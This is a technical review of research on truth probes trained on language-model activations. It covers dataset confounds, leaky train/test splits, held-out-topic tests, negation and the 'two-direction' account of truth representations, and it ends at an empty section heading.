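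*Judging by the Cover* (2026) used the second approach on benchmarks for factual accuracy and hallucination. A classifier using six surface features of the text had an AUROC of 0.973 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, where the two classes differ clearly in word count. Its AUROC was 0.821 on MedHallu, which pairs a reference conclusion from medical research with a hallucinated answer written by a language model. Word count alone gave 0.710 on MedHallu, so length explained only part of the classifier's performance. These benchmarks use freer text than the standard truth sets, but the classifier again benefited from how the datasets' builders had produced the wrong answers.

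The truth dataset in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) is designed to limit such cues. It uses 37 relations in which a subject normally has a single correct object, with one handwritten template for each relation. Every subject gets one true sentence and one false sentence, which differ only in the object. The false object is the correct object of another subject in the same relation. If each object appears about as often in false sentences as in true ones, no template, subject or object predicts the label by itself. A 38th relation was dropped because only 758 of its 1,657 subjects could be given a false object.

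This balance also means that every subject, and often the object too, appears in linked sentences with opposite labels. If single rows were split at random, linked sentences could land on both sides of the split, and a probe that had learned to associate their shared words with the training label would misclassify the test sentence.

### Linked statements with opposite labels

Samuel Marks, who wrote *The Geometry of Truth* with Tegmark, ran into such errors in an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B. He shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which should destroy its information about cities. He then trained logistic-regression probes on 80 per cent of the cities set and 80 per cent of its negated version, and tested them on the rest. A probe for truth should therefore have been about 50 per cent accurate, but some accuracies were far lower. A reader commenting on the LessWrong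 post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* asked how any reasonable training method could do worse than chance.

Marks suggested that the probe had picked up accidental patterns in single words. If most training statements containing "India" happen to be true, the probe may learn to label such statements as true. But "India" has no correlation with truth in the full dataset, so the test set must then contain more false "India" statements than true ones, and the probe's rule fails there.

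A small case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose ten statements mention India, five of them true, and a random split puts eight in training and two in the test set. The probe labels each test statement with the majority label for "India" in training, and guesses if there is a tie. There are 45 ways to choose the two test statements:

| Test statements | Number of ways | Training statements | Probe's accuracy on the two |
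|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 10 | 3 true, 5 false | 0% |
| Both false | 10 | 5 true, 3 false | 0% |
| One of each | 25 | 4 true, 4 false | 50% on average |

The average accuracy is $\frac{25}{45} \times \frac{1}{2}$, or about 28 per cent. No split of these ten statements gives the rule an expected accuracy above 50 per cent, because whichever label is more common in the training set is less common in the test set.

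The effect shrinks as the number of statements per word grows. With 100 balanced statements about India, split 80/20, the same rule would be about 42 per cent accurate, and with 1,000 about 47 per cent. If there are only two statements, with opposite labels, and one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that copies the training label is always wrong. Small groups therefore distort the test score most, and a dataset with thousands of rows can still consist of small groups.

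Marks's combined data has exactly as many true statements as false ones for every country, because the negated set repeats each city–country pair with "not" inserted and the label reversed. Each test statement also had an 80 per cent chance of having its own negation in the training data. If the shuffled model's activations for the two sentences were similar, this would also have lowered accuracy, although Marks's explanation mentions only the country names.

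The reader who raised the question accepted the explanation. Marks also ran a check on 10,000 new inputs, each made of random text from the language model followed by a likely or unlikely next token, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". He said this was mainly to make sure that accuracies far below 50 per cent do not occur in a larger dataset. The check supports his explanation only indirectly, because the new inputs differed from the city statements in content and structure as well as in number.

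Using wording alone, Garg got an accuracy of 0.46 on the cities set and 0.45 on the negated set. Both are below chance, as Marks's explanation predicts, but their uncertainty ranges reach 0.52 and 0.50, so ordinary sampling error could also explain the shortfall.

Linked rows can even lower a score when training and test statements come from separate datasets. Garg also trained a classifier on the wording of the cities set and tested it on the negated set, where its accuracy was 0.35. According to Garg, the classifier had memorised city–country pairs, which had the opposite labels in the negated set. A linear classifier that had learned almost nothing from the wording scored 0.47, near chance. The drop to 0.35 differs from the reversal that Poulis and colleagues found in activations from early layers, because Garg's classifier did not use a language model.

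*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of this problem, which it lists as a pitfall in Yen's own earlier analysis. The data come from NQ-Swap, a set of questions with accompanying passages. One version of each example replaces the correct answer in the passage with another name or value of the same type, so the passage conflicts with what the language model learned in training. The other version has no such conflict. Yen trained a logistic-regression probe to tell the versions apart, using 852 activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

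A random split by row often put one version of an example in training and the other in the test set, so the test row was nearly a copy of a training row but had the opposite label. At layer 8, held-out accuracy was 0.244 with this split and 0.56 when Yen kept both versions of each example on the same side.

NQ-Swap is about conflicts between context and memory, so its labels don't mark plain statements as true or false. But its pairs are built the same way as those in many truth datasets. The size of the error probably depends on how much real signal competes with the memorised content. Layer 8 scored only 0.56, so it had little real signal, while the best layer reached about 0.88 with the corrected split. A leaky split can therefore also mislead a researcher who chooses a layer by held-out accuracy.

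Datasets with negations have this structure by design. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses statements about cities, medical treatments and word definitions, in which each pairing, correct or incorrect, appears in both affirmative and negated form. "[Drug] is indicated for the treatment of [disease]" and the same sentence with "not" have opposite labels. The negations stop a probe from relying on the pairing alone. But with a random 80/20 split of rows, 80 per cent of the test statements would have their negation in training. A probe that copied the label of the nearest training statement would then be right only about 10 per cent of the time.

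### Sampling with replacement

In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter proposed drawing both the training and the test set from the full dataset with replacement, so a row can be drawn more than once and can appear in both sets. The commenter suggested drawing about 500 training and 100 test statements from each of the two city sets. Because the draws are independent, a surplus of true "India" statements in training no longer implies a shortage in the test set. A probe that relied on the majority label for each country would be right half the time on average.

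The price is that some test statements are exact copies of training statements. The commenter pointed this out and thought it acceptable. For the cities set, with 1,496 rows, the expected share of test draws that also appear among 500 training draws is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1496}\right)^{500} \approx 0.28.$$

The two sets together would give 1,000 training statements, far fewer than the 5,120 numbers in an activation, so a linear probe could probably memorise all of them. If it did, and guessed on test statements it had not seen, its test accuracy would be about 64 per cent. On a shuffled model, where accuracy should be 50 per cent, that result could easily be mistaken for a weak truth signal.

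Sampling with replacement is therefore a reasonable way to check whether negative dependence explains a score below chance, but a poor way to estimate how a probe will do on new statements. Removing duplicate rows from the test set would not fix this, because the remaining test statements would again be the ones left out of training, with the opposite surplus. A grouped split avoids both errors in Marks's data if it keeps all four sentences about a city together. Every "in India" statement is then on the same side of the split as its "not in India" counterpart, so the training set cannot have a surplus either way.

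## Experiments that hold out a whole topic

A grouped split does not remove cues shared across a whole topic, such as the word "solid" in sentences about chemical elements. Leave-one-topic-out testing removes those cues too. The researcher trains a probe on all topics but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each topic.

### Training on five topics and testing on the sixth

Azaria and Mitchell used this design to test a method they called SAPLMA. They gave each sentence of their True-False dataset to one of Meta's language models, OPT-6.7b or Llama-2-7b, and recorded activations of 4,096 numbers. Their classifier, a neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, output the probability that the sentence was true. They trained it for five passes through the data and did not tune its settings. They didn't know which layer would carry information about truth, so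 they trained separate classifiers for layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. For each held-out topic, they trained the classifier three times, starting from different random weights, and averaged the accuracies.

They held out the topic because a classifier trained on it could learn how its facts relate to each other, such as which symbols go with which elements. They wanted the classifier to succeed only by extracting what the language model itself "believes" about a sentence.

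The table gives accuracy for the best layer of each language model. The BERT column is a control, for which they trained the same network on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model.

| Held-out topic | BERT | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | Llama-2-7b, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 54% | 81% | 92% |
| Inventions | 55% | 73% | 89% |
| Elements | 56% | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 52% | 61% | 78% |
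| Companies | 55% | 81% | 87% |
| Scientific facts | 53% | 68% | 83% |
| Average | 54% | 71% | 83% |

The BERT result matters most for interpreting the other two. If some feature of the wording predicted truth in all six topics, a network trained on BERT's vectors could probably have used it too, but the network did little better than chance. Prompting OPT-6.7b directly was no better, with 54 per cent accuracy when the prompt included three or five labelled examples from the test topic.

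Azaria and Mitchell suggest that accuracy varies by topic because the language models' training data contained more about cities and companies than about elements and animals, but they did not test this. They chose the best layer by its accuracy on the held-out topics, so the averages of 71 and 83 per cent overestimate accuracy on a seventh topic. The overestimate is probably small because there were only five layers to choose from.

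### Comparing a new topic with a familiar one

Measuring how much accuracy falls when the topic changes requires the accuracy on new sentences from a familiar topic, which Azaria and Mitchell do not report. The closest figure they give is accuracy on the training sentences, which averaged 86.4 per cent for layer 20 of OPT-6.7b. When they shuffled the training labels, training accuracy was 62.5 per cent, and they concluded that the network could not completely overfit its training data. But each training set had between 4,626 and 5,472 sentences, and even a linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of that many points in general position. The low accuracy is more likely due to the short training. The drop from 86 per cent in training to 71 per cent in testing combines the effects of memorisation and the change of topic.

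Srey, Wu and Luu (2025) measured same-topic accuracy in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, though on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a SAPLMA classifier on 80 per cent of each topic and tested it on the rest. Accuracy was 84 per cent on animals and elements, 88 per cent on companies and 94 to 95 per cent on the other three topics, and averaged 90 per cent. The gap between these results and the held-out results for Llama-2-7b is 3 points for cities and 15 for elements. Some of that gap must come from the difference between the language models. The newer model also did far better when simply asked whether a statement was true, with an average accuracy of 85 per cent.

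Srey and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they tested their detector on both its training topic and a new one, with the same language model. They asked Llama-3.1 to check each statement in writing, then trained a classifier on the activations from that answer, using the model's stated confidence in place of true/false labels. On cities, the classifier was 93.8 per cent accurate after training on cities and 91.8 per cent after training on animals. On animals, it was 80.2 per cent accurate after training on animals and 73.8 per cent after training on cities. These losses are modest, but the activations come from passages in which the model discusses whether a statement is correct, and such passages probably resemble each other across topics more than the statements do.

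Training on a single topic and testing on the others is a harder version of the experiment. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, did this with the True-False topics and the chat version of Llama-2-7b. SAPLMA's accuracy averaged 65.6 per cent with the last layer and 57.7 per cent with layer 16, which had given 83 per cent in the original experiment. The chat model, the smaller training sets and the different training settings could all have contributed to the drop. A mean-difference probe was 55.7 per cent accurate with the last layer.

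Zhang and colleagues also compared the mean-difference directions of the six topics. The cosines ranged from 0.25, between cities and inventions, to 0.70, between animals and scientific facts. Adding the question "Is the above statement correct?" to each statement raised all the cosines to between 0.73 and 0.85. With a similar question, SAPLMA's average accuracy rose from 65.6 to 77.4 per cent. The training topics and labels had not changed, so the poor transfer without a question does not mean the language model lacked a common signal for truth. The probe was also not merely detecting the answer the model was about to give, since the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" classified only 62 per cent of the statements correctly.

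### Making the false statements plausible

*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original experiment with 20 probes for each layer, using the published sentences and the original code, which Azaria and Mitchell supplied on request. Average accuracy was 82.8 per cent for Llama-2-7b at layer 16 (originally 83.0) and 71.1 per cent for OPT-6.7b at layer 20 (originally 71.0). A few individual results changed more. For example, accuracy on inventions at Llama's last layer rose from 67 to 75 per cent. The original averages therefore did not depend on lucky starting weights, but the reproduction could not reveal faults in the sentences because it reused them.

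Servedio and colleagues make four criticisms of those sentences. They follow rigid templates, so a probe may learn to handle only that form. They come from tables and include absurd falsehoods such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", so they may be unlike anything the language model would write. Nobody checked whether the model knew the facts. Finally, some properties have very few possible values, such as solid, liquid and gas, which can make statements about them easier to classify. Missing knowledge would lower a probe's score, while rigid templates and short lists of values could raise it.

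Their first remedy was to choose false values that the model found plausible, as measured by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. They excluded the scientific facts, which do not come from a table. For each true statement in the other five topics, they:

1. put every other value of the same property from the dataset into the sentence;
2. had the language model compute the perplexity of each version;
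3. kept the fact only if the true version was among the most predictable tenth;
4. kept the false versions whose perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true one;
5. drew one of these at random, favouring the more predictable ones.

For example, the original dataset has a false sentence giving tantalum the symbol Cs, and the new one gives it Tm. The filter removed most of the data. The original five topics have 5,472 sentences, while the Llama version has 1,570, only 116 of which are about animals.

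The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b at layer 16, with the test topic always held out of training. The first two accuracy columns are for probes trained on the original sentences, and the last is for probes trained on the new ones.

| Held-out topic | New test sentences | Original training, original test | Original training, new test | New training, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 674 | 92% | 89% | 93% |
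| Inventions | 336 | 88% | 79% | 80% |
| Elements | 118 | 70% | 68% | 66% |
| Animals | 116 | 79% | 58% | 63% |
| Companies | 326 | 87% | 78% | 83% |

On these five topics, the average for the original probes fell from 83.2 per cent to 74.5 per cent on the new test sentences. Training on the new sentences raised it only to 76.9 per cent, so the new test sentences were harder for probes trained on either set. For OPT-6.7b at layer 20, the average fell from 71.9 to 64.8 per cent, and training on the new sentences did not help.

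Servedio and colleagues take this as partial support for Azaria and Mitchell, and it is strong support for the claim that the original probes measured more than how probable a text is. Every false sentence in the new set is nearly as predictable as its true counterpart, or more predictable. A probe that measured only probability would therefore score around 50 per cent or lower, and the original probes scored much higher on four of the five topics.

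On animals, the probe's score fell from 79 to 58 per cent, which is too large a drop to blame on having only 116 test sentences. Some of the oddest falsehoods in the original dataset were in the animals table, so part of the original score there may have come from detecting absurdity. The overall fall may understate how much the probes relied on implausible falsehoods, because the filter also removed true statements with high perplexity, which should have made the test easier. But perplexity is an uncertain guide to what a model has learned because, as the paper acknowledges, models can give similar perplexity to sentences they have seen in training and sentences they haven't.

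### Testing on the model's own answers

Language models make mistakes that differ from plausible falsehoods written in fixed templates, so Servedio and colleagues collected models' own mistakes for a second test. They asked each model questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with reference answers, and sampled ten full-sentence answers per question. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then judged each answer against the reference. The researchers kept only questions that the tested model answered correctly about half the time, so that each question supplied both true and false sentences. One question gave the true sentence "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and the false sentence "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". The Llama version has about 5,000 sentences answering questions from 14 quiz websites, and the researchers treated each website as a topic to hold out.

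Even probes trained on this kind of sentence did poorly, averaging 59.4 per cent accuracy at the best layer for Llama-2-7b and 58.3 per cent for OPT-6.7b. One Llama probe gave a probability of 0.79 to the true statement that Roquefort cheese is made from sheep's milk, and 0.85 to the false statement that it is made from cow's milk.

Probes trained on the original True-False sentences did about as well. For OPT-6.7b their best average was 57.7 per cent. For Llama-2-7b at layer 16, they scored 65 per cent on one quiz website, compared with 63 for the probes trained on the model's answers, and 57 per cent on another, compared with 64. Training on five thousand examples of natural text did not give a good probe for either model, so the result is not simply a failure to transfer from templates to natural text.

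Results on two other question sets were similar. On answers to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, accuracy was between 48 and 54 per cent after training on half of the answers, and between 46 and 57 per cent after training on the True-False sentences. On answers about five subjects from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, most scores were between 45 and 60 per cent, and one reached 71 per cent, but on only 72 sentences.

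Errors by the GPT-4o mini judge can't explain scores this low. If a probe were really 83 per cent accurate, more than a third of the judge's labels would have to be wrong at random to bring its measured accuracy down to 59 per cent.

The choice of questions is a more likely reason. When a model gives the right answer five times out of ten, it may encode the fact but sometimes output a wrong answer, as Servedio and colleagues assume, or it may be choosing at random between two candidates. If it is choosing at random, its activations may contain nothing that marks the right one. In ordinary use, a probe can also catch many errors by recognising the kinds of question that the model tends to get wrong, but that doesn't help here because every question has about as many right answers as wrong ones. The 59 per cent therefore measures how well a probe separates right from wrong answers on questions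 that the model gets right about half the time, and a detector's accuracy on all of a model's output could be much higher.

### When the ranking transfers but the cut-off does not

Azaria and Mitchell's own test on text written by a language model had a less discouraging result. They gave OPT-6.7b a true statement that was not in their dataset, let it write the next sentence, and discarded anything that wasn't a factual claim. Three people used the web to check the remaining 245 sentences and agreed on almost all of them. By majority vote, they judged 48.6 per cent to be true.

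Probes trained on all six True-False topics ranked these sentences better than they classified them and needed a higher cut-off, as the earlier figures for layer 28 showed. Using the last layer, Azaria and Mitchell got an AUROC of 0.76, and tuning the cut-off raised accuracy from 62 to 71 per cent. In the reproduction by Servedio and colleagues, accuracy rose from 64 to 73 per cent.

A simple model reproduces most of these numbers. Suppose the scores of true and false sentences have Gaussian distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of +½ and −½. The AUROC is then $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.76, wherever the cut-off lies. With equal numbers of true and false sentences and a cut-off at $c$, accuracy is

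$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\Phi\big(\tfrac{1}{2} - c\big) + \Phi\big(\tfrac{1}{2} + c\big)\Big].$$

This gives 69 per cent at the best cut-off, $c = 0$, and 62 per cent when the cut-off is one standard deviation too low. The fit is imperfect because, at the lower cut-off, the model labels 81 per cent of the sentences true, while the real probes labelled about 70 per cent true.

The training data are a likely reason for the shift. Most of the false values were random, so a probe can learn to give low scores only to statements that are plainly wrong. OPT's own errors are more plausible and get higher scores. Azaria and Mitchell similarly suspected that their probes were accepting any sentence that seemed plausible.

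A researcher who has labelled examples for tuning the cut-off could also train on them. Srey and colleagues trained on 80 per cent of the 245 sentences, using activations from Llama-3.1, and got about 80 per cent accuracy on the remaining 49. The newer model may account for much of the improvement. Accuracy measured on 49 sentences also has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

Tuning the cut-off can also help to diagnose a failure. On the TriviaQA answers, the best Llama average fell from 59.4 to 58.7 per cent after tuning, which suggests that the probes were ranking the answers badly, in addition to any error in the cut-off.

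A change in the proportion of true statements can also lower a score without harming the ranking. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) separated these effects for a classifier that labels news articles as real or fake from their words alone. On new topics, its F1 score, which combines missed fakes and false alarms at a fixed cut-off, fell from 0.99 to 0.81. After Verma resampled the test articles to restore the usual share of fakes, F1 was 0.94. Average precision, which measures ranking, had fallen only from 0.9995 to 0.9475. The True-False topics are nearly balanced, so class balance has little effect on the results above, but in real use most of a detector's input could well be true.

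### Cues that all the topics share

Holding out a topic removes only the cues unique to that topic, and topics can share cues. Sentences about cities and about companies can both end in the name of a country, as in "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" and "Meta Platforms has headquarters in United States". If one country dominates the table of companies, a probe could learn to rate sentences that name it as more likely to be true, and do the same for sentences about cities. The BERT classifier could have used the same cue but was only 54 per cent accurate on cities, so the effect is probably small.

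A cue that works equally well in every topic is a bigger problem, because holding out a topic cannot reveal it. If all six topics had the confound from the earlier two-feature example at the same strength, the biased probe would score 98.7 per cent on a held-out topic, just as it did on its own source. The ill-fitting values in false sentences could be such a cue in the five table-based topics. A probe that detected them would do well on each of these topics after training on the other four.

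The scientific facts are a partial check on this, since ChatGPT wrote both the true statements and their opposites. With Llama-2-7b, a probe trained only on the five table-based topics was still 83 per cent accurate on the scientific facts, which is hard to explain by a quirk of the tables. But the opposite of a well-known fact is often an improbable sentence too, so a probe that detects probable text could also have scored well. The test with plausible falsehoods is better evidence that the probe wasn't just detecting probable text.

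Verma's news classifier could use the same cue in every topic. All the real articles in its corpus came from one news agency and all the fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, so the agency's style marked real articles whatever the topic. The classifier still ranked articles almost perfectly when the topics changed. On LIAR, a separate collection of political claims rated by fact-checkers, the same classifier and two others had AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.57. These classifiers worked on words rather than activations, but a truth probe could fail in the same way if the datasets for its training and test topics were built alike.

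One check that takes little compute is to train a second classifier on wording alone, with the same topics held out. Garg did this for a transfer experiment by Marks and Tegmark, in which probes trained on comparisons between numbers classified Spanish–English translations. The wording classifier was 49 per cent accurate on the translations, while the published probes were 97 per cent accurate for both LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. Shared wording therefore can't account for that transfer. This check can't rule out a confound that arises inside the language model, such as the probability the model assigns to the text. To rule that out, the held-out topic needs false statements to which the model assigns the same probability as the true ones.

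## Experiments that change the wording or form of statements

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value but keeps its topic and names. It also tends to remove the correlation between truth and text probability, whereas changing the topic can leave that correlation intact. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used negation to test the kind of probe that Azaria and Mitchell had built.

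### Adding "not"

They trained neural-network probes on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 60 layers, using the activation just before the full stop. They used the six True-False topics and 10,000 statements about capitals. They then negated some of the scientific facts and company statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true.

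The table shows accuracy for three late layers. For "Affirmative only", the training data had no negations and no statements on the test topic. For "Some negations", it had all the affirmative statements, including those on the test topic, plus the negations from the other topics.

| Test statements | Training data | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Affirmative only | 81% | 82% | 83% |
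| Negated facts | Affirmative only | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Negated facts | Some negations | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies | Affirmative only | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Negated companies | Affirmative only | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Negated companies | Some negations | 60% | 63% | 57% |

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sets but not in slightly more general data. They list several candidates, such as "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". The first doesn't fit the results for scientific facts, because a probe for it would label every negated statement false and be right about half the time, whereas the actual accuracy was 37 per cent. To be right much less than half the time, a probe must on average give higher scores to false negated statements than to true ones. This reversal was only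 partial, since completely reversing a probe that is 82 per cent accurate would give an accuracy of 18 per cent. The evidence of a reversal is weaker for companies, where sampling error alone could explain an accuracy of 46 per cent on 550 negated statements.

The training data can explain much of the poor performance after adding negations, which makes the results weaker evidence against the language model. Only 3 per cent of the training set contained a negation, because the 550 negated company statements joined about 16,000 affirmative ones. The training set also included the affirmative version of every negated fact in the test, with the opposite label. A probe that had memorised "the earth orbits the sun" as true would tend to label the negated sentence true as well. Linked pairs cause the same error under a random split.

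Levinstein and Herrmann also tried a method that needs no truth labels, contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues had introduced in 2022. It takes pairs made of a statement and its negation, to which the probe gives probabilities $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$, and minimises the average of

$$(1 - p^{+} - p^{-})^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. A probe for truth would make both terms small, but so would a probe that gives 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one. The trained probe did roughly the latter. At layer 56, its average output was 0.990 for affirmative sentences and 0.012 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 57 per cent. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by standardising the activations of each group separately, but the same procedure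 failed here.

### Training on statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark asked whether better training data would help. They trained linear probes on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each on one of five training sets: statements about cities, statements about cities with their negations, "larger than" statements, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together, and a control set without factual claims. They tested each probe on all their datasets, which included single-topic sets, pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or", and three more varied collections from earlier work.

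Adding the opposite statements to the training data improved average accuracy on the other datasets. For cities, most of the gain came from negated translations, so training on one set of sentences with "not" mainly helped with another. The gain from adding "smaller than" statements is more informative, because neither comparison set resembles the rest of the test data. The two comparison sets contain the same pairs of numbers, but the first number is bigger in the true statements of one set and the false statements of the other, so a probe trained on both can't use that feature to predict truth.

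The control set tests whether probes respond only to text probability. It has 10,000 pieces of non-factual text, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely according to LLaMA-13B. A probe trained to tell these endings apart worked well on some truth datasets, including the Spanish–English translations, but did worse than chance on others, especially those where truth and text probability are negatively correlated. The correlation is 0.95 for the translations and −0.89 for their negations.

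These correlations make it possible to predict how different probes would do:

| What the probe responds to | Translations | Negated translations |
|---|---|---|
| Probable text | Well above chance | Well below chance |
| "True and contains no negation" | Well above chance | About chance |
| Truth | Well above chance | Well above chance |

A probe that does well on both sets can't be using text probability alone, though it could still be using it in part. The probe could also be responding to what people commonly believe, because Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements and say that they cannot separate truth from common belief.

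They also tested whether changing activations along a probe's direction changes the language model's output. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a translation statement followed by "This statement is:" and added the direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. An effect of 0 means the output didn't change. An effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones, or true statements "FALSE" as confidently as false ones.

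| Training data of mean-difference probe | Effect on false statements | Effect on true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Larger than | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Adding "smaller than" statements made probes more accurate on translations but reduced the intervention's effect on the model's output, which surprised Marks and Tegmark. The control direction had a large effect although its probe was a poor classifier of truth in general. All the test statements were affirmative translations, for which truth and probability almost coincide, so the experiment can't show whether a direction represents truth or probability. The same intervention on negated translations would be a better test.

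### A direction that reverses with negation

Training on both kinds of sentence could work because the language model has a single direction for truth that affirmative data fail to isolate, or because the probe combines separate directions for affirmative and negated statements. Bürger and colleagues proposed a model of the activations to settle this. They approximate the activation of statement $j$ in dataset $i$ as

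$$\hat{h}_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation in the dataset, $\tau_{ij}$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p_i$ is 1 for an affirmative dataset and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction, which points from false to true statements in both kinds of dataset. The vector $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative datasets and from true to false in negated ones. They chose both vectors by least squares, minimising the total squared distance between the approximations and the real activations.

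In an affirmative dataset, $p_i = 1$, so the average true activation minus the average false one is

$$2(t_G + t_P).$$

A mean-difference probe trained on such data therefore mixes the two vectors in equal measure, and more affirmative statements won't change that. In a negated dataset the difference is $2(t_G - t_P)$. Projecting this onto the affirmative probe's direction gives the gap between the average scores of true and false negated statements:

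$$4(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = 4\left(\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2\right).$$

If $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, the probe still gives true statements higher scores on average. If they are equally long, true and false statements have the same average score, and if $t_P$ is longer, false statements score higher on average. The vector $t_P$ thus acts like the reversed confound in the earlier two-feature example.

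By the arithmetic in that example, if a share $q$ of the training statements are negated, a fraction $1 - 2q$ of $t_P$ remains in the mean difference, so equal numbers of negated and affirmative statements remove it. In the test on negated scientific facts, the share was 3.3 per cent, which would leave about 93 per cent of $t_P$. That test used neural networks, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it helps explain why so few negations helped little.

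Bürger and colleagues fitted the two vectors to layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, using affirmative and negated statements on six topics and holding out one topic at a time. Along $t_G$, AUROC was close to 1 for both forms. Along $t_P$, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found similar pairs of directions in other models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

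They then compared four classifiers, all trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. One was their own method, which finds $t_G$ and a direction that separates affirmative from negated sentences, then fits a logistic regression to each activation's two projections. The extra direction lets the cut-off differ between the two kinds of sentence. Average accuracy on unseen topics was:

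| Method | Accuracy on unseen topics |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94.6% |
| The two-direction method | 93.9% |
| Mean-difference probe | 92.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% |

Ordinary logistic regression did as well as the special method, so most of the improvement over affirmative-only training probably comes from the balanced data. Contrast-consistent search scored 84.8 per cent, so its failure on LLaMA 30b was not inevitable, although its accuracy varied considerably from run to run.

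The two-direction method was better than logistic regression on "and" and "or" statements (such as "It is the case both that [statement 1] and that [statement 2]"), neither of which was in the training data. It also did well on German translations, with accuracy only a few percentage points lower than in English. When Bürger and colleagues added negated statements to a training set of affirmative city statements, the resulting direction separated true from false "and" and "or" statements better. Adding "and" and "or" statements to the training set as well made little further difference.

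In another experiment, Bürger and colleagues removed everything along $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the activations and trained again on statements about cities. The new direction still separated true from false statements about cities, but it did not work on other topics. So the activations must contain features that correlate with truth only within a topic, and a small set of topics can hide how narrow these features are. Bürger and colleagues therefore used the same number of statements from each topic, to keep a large topic from pulling the estimate of $t_G$ towards its own features.

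They don't claim to have found the whole structure, and other kinds of statement could need further directions. After each dataset is centred, two principal components (the directions of greatest variation) account for more than 60 per cent of the variance among the datasets' average true and false activations. In the raw activations, the same two components account for only about 10 per cent.

### The same training data at different layers

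Poulis and colleagues repeated the test of transfer from affirmative to negated city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reversed scores described earlier, with an AUROC of about 0 on negations, came from layers 4 to 10, where the probes were already near-perfect on affirmative statements. Transfer recovered in the middle layers. At layer 25, a probe trained only on affirmative statements about cities worked well on their negations and on pairs of statements joined by "and".

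The two-direction account can explain this if the relative lengths of $t_G$ and $t_P$ change from layer to layer. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance lies along each vector:

| Layer | Share along $t_G$ | Share along $t_P$ | Predicted transfer to negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | Reversed |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | Near chance |
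| 16 | Larger than $t_P$ | Decreasing | Better than chance |

The last column follows from the difference between the squared lengths, using the shares as a rough guide to the lengths. It matches the reversal in early layers and the later recovery. It is also consistent with Bürger and colleagues' finding that, at layer 12, a direction trained on affirmative statements did not separate true negated statements from false ones.

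Poulis and colleagues therefore describe the two-dimensional structure at layer 12 as a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. Bürger and colleagues' selection criterion may explain why they chose a transitional layer. They looked for the greatest separation between true and false statements, but both $t_G$ and $t_P$ contribute to that separation, so maximising it doesn't favour layers in which $t_G$ dominates. Scores on affirmative statements are no better for choosing a layer, because they are nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. A small set of negated statements, kept separate from the final test data, would be far more useful.

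The training data and the language model both contribute to the failure at layer 7. A probe trained on the same 1,116 statements fails at layer 7 and works at layer 25, so the data alone do not determine the result. But the general direction is already weakly present at layer 7, and adding negations to the training data would help a probe find it.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) makes a similar argument against Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion. It proposes that transfer to negations depends more on the language model than on the probe, and compares base and chat versions of Llama models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For each of six topics, it trains probes on affirmative statements and tests them on the negations. It counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, a low threshold that includes probes barely better than guessing. According to Poulis and colleagues, the work found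 strong transfer across simple logical changes to statements and weaker transfer to complex question sets.

The failures on LLaMA 30b occurred in layers 52 to 60 of 60, so using late layers doesn't guarantee success. That experiment differed from the one on Llama-3.1 in language model, probe type, token and training statements, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered.

### Harder statements and added instructions

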